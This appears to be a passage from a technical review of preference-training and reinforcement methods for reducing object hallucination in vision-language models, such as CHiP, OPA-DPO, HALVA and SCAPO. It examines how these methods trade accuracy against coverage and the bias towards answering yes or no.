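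CHiP's large lead on LLaVA-1.5 shrinks to about four responses on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three models. On AMBER, 20.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's responses contained a hallucination after CHiP and 20.5% after DPO. The LLaVA-1.5 scores may also not be fully comparable. The paper says it retested every method in the same way, but its mDPO scores on these two benchmarks are identical to those that other papers quote from mDPO's original results.

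No method improved Qwen2.5-VL much. One possible reason is that part of the data came from the RLAIF-V dataset, which is older than Qwen2.5-VL, so other models wrote those responses.

The paper's own method adds a span term and a token term to a preference about visual evidence. On LLaVA-NeXT, it lowered the rate to 4.3%. The rate rose to 6.6% without the token term, to 7.0% without the span term, and to only 5.7% without both. If each term helped, removing both should usually raise the rate most, so these differences are probably noise. Removing the preference about visual evidence raised the rate to 9.0%, which is outside the margin of error.

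### Masking the loss against editing the pairs

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) varied both how localised the loss was and how good the pairs were in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. Their method, IC-VCO, puts two images in one prompt and tells the model which one to answer about. Both responses then share a prompt, so the normalising term $Z$ cancels, which it does not do in losses that swap the image.

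To make the pairs, a model plans one change to a picture, such as adding an object, and an image editor carries it out. The model then rewrites the correct answer to fit the new picture, changing as little as possible. A mask marks the changed words, and one part of the loss counts only those words.

LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave averaged 63.35 over five benchmarks when trained with the mask and 63.10 when trained without it, using the same pairs and otherwise the same loss. Changing a confidence threshold elsewhere in the method moved the average by up to 0.23 points, so the mask's gain of 0.25 points is hardly larger than the effect of an arbitrary setting. The cancellation argument implies such a small gain for pairs that differ in a few words.

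Better pairs helped a little more, though not reliably. Deng and colleagues replaced an older dataset, whose contrasting images came from a text-to-image generator, with their 19,453 edited examples. Plain DPO improved by 0.08 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and 1.11 on LLaVA-OneVision, while IC-VCO improved by 0.52 and 0.56. All five existing methods improved on both models, by 0.08 to 1.23 points.

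Removing a term that keeps the preferred response likely had the largest effect in their ablations, lowering the average by 2.2 points. This fits Fodeh and colleagues' warning that DPO can make correct words less likely. Deng and colleagues also measured the harm from a leftover $Z$. Swapping images, as CHiP's image loss does, lowered the score relative to the matching DPO baseline by 1.97 points with generated images and 0.56 with edited ones. CHiP's image loss helped anyway, perhaps because it was added to ordinary DPO rather than replacing it.

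### OPA-DPO and the model's own words

A rival explanation is that the source of the responses matters more than the unit of feedback. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO can hardly learn a preferred response that the starting model would almost never write. This would explain why *RLAIF-V* did so well with a model's own responses to RLHF-V's prompts.

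Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can never learn a response to which the reference model gives a probability near zero. They argue this in part from the penalty for diverging from the reference model, which grows without limit if the trained model gives such a response any real probability. The conclusion is too strong for real language models, which never give a response a probability of exactly zero. Any particular long response is improbable anyway, though it may be typical of the model's writing. A response of 60 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about five in ten billion.

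Their argument about the gradient is more useful. The weight on each pair is $\sigma(-\beta[d(y_w) - d(y_l)])$, which starts at 0.5. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred response is unfamiliar to the model, with a log-probability of −100. A few updates might raise that to −60. If the rejected response's log-probability hasn't changed, the weight drops to about 0.02 and learning from the pair nearly stops, even though the model still has practically no chance of writing the preferred response.

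OPA-DPO is designed to avoid this in four steps:

1. The model writes responses to 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination, notes whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly, and corrects the errors with minimal changes.
3. Supervised training on the corrected responses, together with the dataset's own preferred ones, makes both kinds more likely. Yang and colleagues call this on-policy alignment, or OPA.
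4. The resulting model becomes the reference model for DPO, with extra weight on faulty sentences, a comparison with partly masked images, and a term that keeps the preferred responses likely.

The ablations therefore cover both explanations. All figures are percentages for LLaVA 1.5 7B:

| Training | AMBER: any hallucination | Object HalBench: an invented object | AMBER: Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
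| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 |
| Supervised step only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| Preference step only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| Both steps | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 |
| Both steps, without weights for errors | 12.6 | 17.0 | 46.2 |

Adding the supervised step cut the AMBER rate from 22.6% to 11.6%. With 1,004 images, that drop is far larger than sampling error, and so is the ten-point drop on Object HalBench. The weights helped by one point on AMBER and four on Object HalBench, or about ten and twelve responses, and neither difference is clearly more than chance. On the 13B model, the weights helped by about two points on each test, so all four results favour them.

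It is less clear that the supervised step worked by bringing the data on-policy. The step also trained the model directly on thousands of accurate descriptions, which helped even without DPO. If its main contribution was to make DPO more effective, DPO should achieve more after it. For the 7B model, DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without the supervised step and by 11.6 points after it, so the two effects roughly added up. The 13B model fits the theory better on AMBER, where DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points alone and 8.6 after the supervised step. On Object HalBench, however, DPO helped the 13B model slightly less after the supervised step than without it.

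Yang and colleagues also show that DPO alone barely changed the probability of GPT-4V's corrections. It still cut the 7B model's AMBER rate by about a third, so a model can learn from a pair what to avoid without learning to write the preferred response.

*Beyond Saying Less* later trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with OPA-DPO and with plain DPO, using preference data built from the model's own responses. On AMBER captions, OPA-DPO scored 67.8, below both DPO (77.7) and the model before this training (76.5). This score combines accuracy with coverage, so a model can lose points by leaving objects out. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, OPA-DPO answered 85.4% correctly and DPO 71.8%. OPA-DPO's large advantage on LLaVA 1.5 evidently depends on the model, the data or the test.

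### Controls from online training

Three studies from October 2026 vary the unit of credit more systematically, but they use online training, where the model keeps generating new outputs. The SCAPO method in *Beyond Saying Less*, which rewards parts of sentences separately, also uses online training.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) includes a control that the work on stored pairs lacks. It trains text-only models on several rewards at once, using weights to direct each reward to the tokens that seem to decide it. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response eliminated the gain over the baseline, so the location of the weights mattered, not just their uneven sizes.

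In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finer credit raised the overall score, but the finest credit beat per-frame credit only when it was smoothed. The score was 54.5 with uniform credit, 56.5 with separate credit for each frame, and 57.7 with credit for small areas within frames, smoothed over 3×3 neighbourhoods. Without smoothing, credit for small areas scored 55.1. Maps of where credit belongs contain errors, and smoothing probably averages some of them out. The same would apply to a loss that relies on an AI labeller's exact span boundaries.

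*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares three levels of credit for an agent that edits videos, but each level also uses a different source of information. The coarsest uses a reward for the finished video, the middle one adds a process reward model's score for each action, and the finest learns from reference answers or suggestions. A difference in results could therefore come from the extra information rather than the smaller unit of credit.

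### How each side can read the results

People who favour localised losses can argue that the tests on stored pairs put those losses at a disadvantage. *RLHF-V* and IC-VCO added their weights or masks to pairs that differed in only a few words, where plain DPO already localises much of the credit. Weights might matter more for two separately written responses, but these studies didn't test that. The tests were also small. Reliably detecting a five-point difference at hallucination rates near 55% would take about 1,550 responses from each model, more than ten times the size of MHumanEval. The average effects also mostly favour localised credit, including in Sarkar and Etemad's video experiments, where a span reward added 0.8 points. That consistency is some evidence that localising helps, although teams rarely publish a method with a component that made it worse.

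Changes to the pairs have made bigger differences than localised credit has. Changing CHiP's rejected image erased its advantage over DPO, while adding weights to RLHF-V's corrections changed three responses. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* compares four released versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B, all trained with DPO-style losses, that differ mainly in how their preference data was built. The share of object mentions that were invented fell by 11.0 points for RLAIF-V and 2.3 for HA-DPO. The datasets also differ in size, so this isn't a clean test of quality, but no change to the weights on individual words has produced a gap that large with the pairs held fixed.

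Even if the gains come from better pairs, span-level labelling keeps much of its value, because annotators have to find the wrong words before they can correct them. A minimally edited pair still shows where those words were, even if the loss treats every word the same. The evidence for giving corrected words more weight in the loss is weaker than the evidence for making the corrections, but a team that already has corrected pairs can test the weighting without collecting more labels.

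## Fewer errors or fewer claims?

Most of the results so far measure how often a model invents something, and a model can lower that rate by saying less. If the kitchen description stopped after the loaf of bread, it would contain no errors, but it would leave out the kettle, the cups and the sink. To tell whether training made a model more accurate or just made it say less, researchers have to check whether it still names the objects it used to name correctly.

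Cutting the end of a description helps most. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, LLaVA 1.5 7B described 500 COCO photographs in about 90 words each, and 14.4% of its object mentions were invented. When the same descriptions were cut to about 52 words, the share fell to 7.7%. The paper's counts imply that about a quarter of the object mentions in the removed text were wrong. A model that only learned to stop sooner could therefore nearly halve its hallucination rate without getting better at recognizing objects.

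### Stopping the original model early

A language model ends a response by writing a special end token. Adding a constant to that token's score at every step makes the model stop sooner. For each of four released preference-trained versions of LLaVA 1.5, the study adjusts this constant until the original model has the same recall as the trained one, meaning that it names the same share of the objects present. If $H$ is the invented share of object mentions, early stopping reproduces this fraction of the trained model's gain:

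$$s = \frac{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{stopped early}}}{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{trained}}}$$

CHAIR-DPO bases its preferences on CHAIR scores, while CSR bases them on the model's own scores combined with CLIP's. The two figures in the last column come from separate sets of 500 photographs.

| Model | Invented share of mentions | Recall | Words | Kinds of object named | Gain reproduced by stopping |
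|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 | 61%, 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 | 77%, 61% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 | 86%, 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 | unclear |

HA-DPO's gain is too small for the fraction reproduced by early stopping to mean much, and at equal recall the study found no measurable gain. RLAIF-V does best. At a recall of about 68%, 3.4% of its mentions are invented, compared with 7.7% for the original model stopped early. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%, and stopping the original model early reproduced 20% of its gain.

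The trained models name fewer kinds of object without stopping early. RLAIF-V's descriptions are slightly longer than the original model's but name a third fewer kinds. Comparing models at equal length would therefore miss most of the lost coverage.

Making the trained models write more by penalizing the end token doesn't recover most of the missing objects either. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR regained only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated something already named. The original model's descriptions still contained about half of the real objects that these versions missed. However, only about 40% of the objects that the original named and the trained versions left out were real, and the rest were invented.

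Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. No version had a clear gain in F1 when each kind of object was counted once. RLAIF-V's score rose from 76.9 to 78.7, just short of statistical significance, and CSR's fell two points on the second set of photographs.

The two effects proved hard to separate when the study tried to restore the missing objects. It added objects back to the trained models' descriptions when the original model had named them with high confidence. This brought recall on new photographs within a point of the original's, but more than half of the additions were wrong. With each kind of object counted once, the share of named objects that were invented was then 21.6% for RLAIF-V, 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8% for CSR, compared with 26.9% for the original. RLAIF-V kept a useful part of its gain, while the other two kept very little.

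RLAIF-V's advantage also shows in its probabilities. Given the original model's descriptions, it made the invented objects about a thousand times less likely on average and the real ones about 15 times less likely. Most of the gap between invented and real objects vanished with the wrong photograph, so RLAIF-V was using the photograph. The other three versions changed the probabilities much less, and their preference for real objects didn't depend on the right photograph.

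The same trade-off appears without further training. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that change how a trained model chooses its words. Hallucination rose and fell with object recall on CHAIR (correlation 0.73) and with coverage on AMBER (0.70). Two methods reduced hallucination on CHAIR while keeping recall steady, though members of the same team developed both.

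Preference training doesn't always reduce coverage. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained Idefics2-8B for three epochs, coverage on AMBER rose from 36.5% to 37.4% with DPO and to 37.7% with mDPO. DPO raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 7.6% to 8.1%, while mDPO lowered it to 6.2%. In the LLaVA study, the released POVID model's recall rose by a point, but the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported a large drop for the same method.

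### Why penalties alone favour silence

Suppose a model is considering a claim that has a probability $p$ of being false. Training gives it $g$ if the claim is true, $-h$ if it is false, and nothing if it leaves the claim out. Making the claim is worthwhile on average only if

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,h > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

If training only penalises errors, the reward $g$ for a correct claim is zero, so every uncertain claim has a negative expected reward, even one that is 95% likely to be true. With equal rewards and penalties, the model should make any claim that is more likely true than false.

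In practice, $g$ can be zero by accident. COCO's labels don't include kettles, so a reward based on them gives no credit for the blue kettle. *Beyond Saying Less* (September 2026) attributes part of the problem to such gaps in the labels and the rest to credit being shared across the whole response. It proposes a dataset, DOPA, to address the gaps and a training method, SCAPO, to address the shared credit.

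### DOPA: labels for what is absent

DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence) labels each of 5,000 COCO training images for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. The team chose objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it wanted to train, often mentioned. GPT-5.5 grouped the names, and people revised the groups. A table of 894 alternative names lets a program look up each object mention during training without using a judge model.

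Qwen3.6-27B supplied the 800,000 verdicts. For objects that caused confusion, the team wrote longer instructions that explained, for example, what counts as a book or how to tell a chair from a bench. People then checked 30 random images for each kind of object. The team revised the instructions and repeated the check until a fresh sample contained no errors.

This is more checking than most AI-made labels get, but 30 images is a small sample. A label with a 5% error rate would pass about one time in five. Nearly half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so a random sample of 30 would often contain no example of the object. The check therefore provides little evidence about how often the labels miss rare objects. When a label misses an object, SCAPO would penalise the model for correctly naming it.

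DOPA recognises an average of 5.13 objects in each of the model's descriptions, compared with 2.73 for COCO's labels.

### SCAPO: a reward for each part of a sentence

SCAPO splits each description into subsentences, which are roughly clauses, and scores each one separately. The general formula has several adjustable weights, but with the settings in the paper the reward for a subsentence takes only four values:

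$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any absent object} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time, and no absent one} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats present objects} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no listed object} \end{cases}$$

Every token in the subsentence gets that value as its advantage. The method does not compare the value with the group's average or pass credit between subsentences.

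Suppose the kitchen description is split at its commas and DOPA's list covers all its objects. For the shared version, suppose GRPO deducts one point per invented object, and the other three responses in the group say only that a woman is slicing bread. The kitchen description then scores −1 and the other three score 0.

| Subsentence | Advantage with shared credit | Advantage with SCAPO |
|---|---|---|
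| A woman stands at a kitchen counter slicing a loaf of bread | −1.73 | +1 |
| a blue kettle stands to her left | −1.73 | +1 |
| a cat sleeps in the corner | −1.73 | −1 |
| two cups sit by the sink | −1.73 | +1 |
| and daylight fills the room | −1.73 | −0.1 |

With shared credit, the four true parts get the same penalty as the clause with the cat, while the three short responses get +0.58 each, so training moves the model towards the short responses. With SCAPO, only the clause with the cat gets a large penalty.

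SCAPO's reward has flaws too. It would still give +1 if the kettle were red or there were four cups, because the labels cover only whether an object is present. A clause that put a nonexistent cat beside the sink would get −1, with no credit for the sink. The model also gets a small penalty for correctly mentioning the daylight.

### Which unit of credit worked

The team trained the model with four kinds of reward and followed the hallucination rate and coverage during training:

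- A response-level penalty for hallucination cut the rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed.
- A response-level score combining accuracy and coverage raised coverage, but hallucination rose to 17%.
- Credit for individual objects was unstable, and both coverage and hallucination increased.
- Credit for subsentences raised coverage steadily and kept hallucination under control.

The paper suggests that object-level credit made the text less coherent. Similarly, in the video experiment, credit for small areas worked well only after smoothing.

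The first run shows what happens with no reward for coverage, which any unit of credit might suffer from. The second is a better test of shared credit, but its score has a built-in bias. If $P$ is the share of named objects that are real and $C$ is coverage, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2PC}{P+C}, \qquad \frac{\partial F/\partial C}{\partial F/\partial P} = \left(\frac{P}{C}\right)^2$$

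On DOPA's labels, Qwen2.5-VL starts with accuracy $P$ at 88.2% and coverage $C$ at 50.5%, so an extra point of coverage raises the score about as much as three extra points of accuracy. Hallucination could rise from 11.8% to 17% and the score would still improve if coverage rose by about two points. The score may therefore reward the increase in hallucination, regardless of which words get the credit.

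A fairer control would add up SCAPO's own rewards over the whole response and give every token the total. The paper doesn't report one.

Its comparison with GRPO has a similar gap, because the appendix omits how the labels became a reward for a whole response. According to the appendix, GRPO and two variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, used the same labels and settings and differed only in how they computed advantages. The results look like those of the penalty-only run. A language model counted an average of 41.63 separate facts in detailed descriptions from the original model, 31.65 after GRPO and 24.31 after DAPO, while SCAPO kept the number close to the original. If the GRPO versions got no reward for coverage, that could explain why they stated fewer facts as well as the shared credit does.

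Two other captioning papers suggest that better rewards can help without local credit. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that adding several rewards together before GRPO compares the group hides how the responses differ on each reward. The harmonic mean has the same problem. It gives a score of 0.72 both to a description with 10% invented objects and 60% coverage and to one with 28% invented objects and 72% coverage. *BalCapRL* instead compares the responses on each reward separately, then combines the results.

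*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares a caption with a reference, checks each difference against the image, and turns the errors into a score for the whole caption. It reports that scoring captions as a whole often reduced hallucinations by increasing omissions. The claim-based score gave more control over the balance between the two, and it preserved or improved performance on captioning and question answering. So judging claims separately can reduce the pressure to omit things, even if the resulting reward applies to every word.

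### More objects, about as many errors

SCAPO mainly affects coverage. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the change in the total number of invented objects.

| Labels used for the test | Invented share of objects | Coverage | Total invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% to 4.8% | 64.0% to 73.2% | up about 12% |
| COCO | 15.1% to 13.4% | 64.3% to 73.7% | unchanged |
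| DOPA | 11.8% to 9.4% | 50.5% to 69.6% | up about 7% |

On these tests, the trained model improved by naming many more real objects, while the number of false ones in a typical description stayed about the same. On MMHal-Bench, which also covers other kinds of mistake, the number of answers with a hallucination fell from 38 to 32 out of 96.

Much of the gain depended on the labels. SCAPO raised coverage on AMBER from 64.0% to 73.2% with DOPA's labels, but only to 66.1% with COCO's. DOPA's labels weren't enough on their own, though. When GRPO used them, its combined score for accuracy and coverage on AMBER fell from 76.5 to 69.9, while SCAPO's rose by 6.3 points to 82.8. On the newer Qwen3-VL, SCAPO raised the score by only 2.8 points.

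Most of SCAPO's gain on AMBER's yes-or-no questions came from having the model describe the image first and then answer with that description in its prompt. In the paper's main table, accuracy rises from 83.9% to 87.4%, but only SCAPO's model was given this extra step. The original model reached 86.9% when it did the same, so the description accounts for 3.0 of the 3.5 points.

General ability hardly changed. Accuracy stayed at 53.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, and fell from 84.8% to 84.4% on the stricter version of MMBench. The paper doesn't report these scores for GRPO, so we can't tell from them whether local credit protects general ability better than shared credit.

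### Answering "no" more often

In the same study, plain DPO's captions scored slightly better than the original model's on AMBER, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%. mDPO and SymMPO also train on pairs of whole responses, and they scored 82.9% and 85.4% on those questions, so pair-level feedback doesn't have to cause such a large loss.

Losses like this likely occur because training makes the model less likely to confirm that an object is present. The paper doesn't report how often the DPO model answered yes, but *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* reports this for RLAIF-V on POPE, where half of the questions concern objects that are present. When the absent objects were chosen at random, RLAIF-V answered yes to 33.5% of the questions and was 82.8% accurate, compared with 40.6% and 88.4% for LLaVA 1.5.

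Those figures imply that RLAIF-V confirmed about 66% of the objects that POPE lists as present, down from 79%, and wrongly confirmed fewer than 1% of the absent ones, down from about 2%. Some of its denials of objects listed as present may be correct, because nearly a tenth of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong.

The loss came almost entirely from this shift. When the study made the original model less likely to answer "yes", so that its "yes" rate matched a trained version's, the two models' accuracies differed by less than 0.8 points. This held for all four trained versions and all three kinds of absent object. On MMStar's multiple-choice questions, where "no" isn't an option, none of the four versions differed significantly from the original. Alqahtani and colleagues saw a smaller drop in "yes" answers after training on HSA-DPO's pairs.

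### HALVA and general ability

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) argue that losses on whole responses damage general ability because they change too much of the model. They train their HALVA models on about 21,500 pairs of correct and partly false descriptions. Gemini writes the correct description from human-written notes on an image, then replaces some objects and details with false ones.

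Let $c_i$ be a correct phrase and $h_i$ the false phrase that replaced it, each following the text of its own response. With $N$ replacements, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(c_i) - \log \pi_\theta(h_i)\big) + \alpha \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

As in RRPO, Sarkar and Etemad's later video method, the first term covers only the phrases that differ, and the second penalises drift from the reference model.

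Training on these pairs does little to reward saying less, because the correct and false versions make about the same number of claims. On AMBER, HALVA raised the 7B model's coverage from 51.0% to 53.0% and lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 32.2%. HA-DPO, which trains on whole responses, reduced that share further, to 30.9%, but lowered coverage to 49.8%. For the 13B model, HALVA barely changed the share, from 30.5% to 30.4%.

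However, local credit doesn't guarantee coverage. OPA-DPO gives extra weight to faulty sentences but still lowered LLaVA 1.5's coverage by almost four points.

Sarkar and colleagues also ran general tests. EOS is a method that trains the model to end its responses sooner.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | HA-DPO | EOS | HALVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2: questions about images | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
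| TextVQA: reading text in images | 58.3 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 58.2 |
| MM-Vet: combined skills | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| MME: perception | 1510.7 | 1502.6 | 1424.4 | 1527.0 |

VQA-v2 has over 107,000 questions, so even the 0.9-point drop for HA-DPO and EOS is much larger than chance would explain. HALVA had no such drop, but its gains on MM-Vet and MME are too small to count as improvements.

A further experiment shows how much of this came from the phrase-level loss. The team trained a model on HALVA's data with HA-DPO's whole-response loss and tuned its settings. The model scored 1508.9 on MME, almost the same as the original model's 1510.7, so with this data the whole-response loss didn't damage the one general ability they tested. But it reduced hallucination much less than HALVA did. On CHAIR, 14.6% of the model's object mentions were invented, compared with 11.7% for HALVA and 15.4%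 for the original model.

The drift penalty probably matters at least as much for general ability as the unit of feedback does. With a very small penalty, HALVA sometimes repeated phrases endlessly or left out details. The penalty worked best when applied to examples from the original model's instruction training, where it directly discourages the model from forgetting what it learned. Developers could add the same penalty to a loss on whole responses.

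HALVA also reduced the habit of saying yes, which helped on HallusionBench, where LLaVA 1.5 7B says yes far too often. The excess fell from 31 to 17 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.0%. On POPE, LLaVA 1.5 already says yes to fewer than half of the questions, so a further shift towards "no" mostly turns correct answers into wrong ones. The same change can therefore look like better grounding on one test and lost ability on another.

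A change in how often models answer yes or no can't explain the drops on TextVQA, which asks models to read words in pictures. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* warns that reducing hallucination can easily weaken this kind of recognition, and tests for it separately. EOS had the largest drop on TextVQA, 3.1 points, although it teaches the model when to stop and doesn't compare responses.

*CapTrack* (2026) found that instruction fine-tuning caused more forgetting than DPO in language models without vision. In its tests on legal data, reasoning scores for Llama models fell by 8.2% after fine-tuning and 1.2% after DPO. Scores fell further on multilingual tests, by about 9% after DPO and, for Llama models, by up to 29.4% after fine-tuning. When a vision-language recipe combines supervised training with preference training, as OPA-DPO does, the supervised step may cause part of any lost ability.
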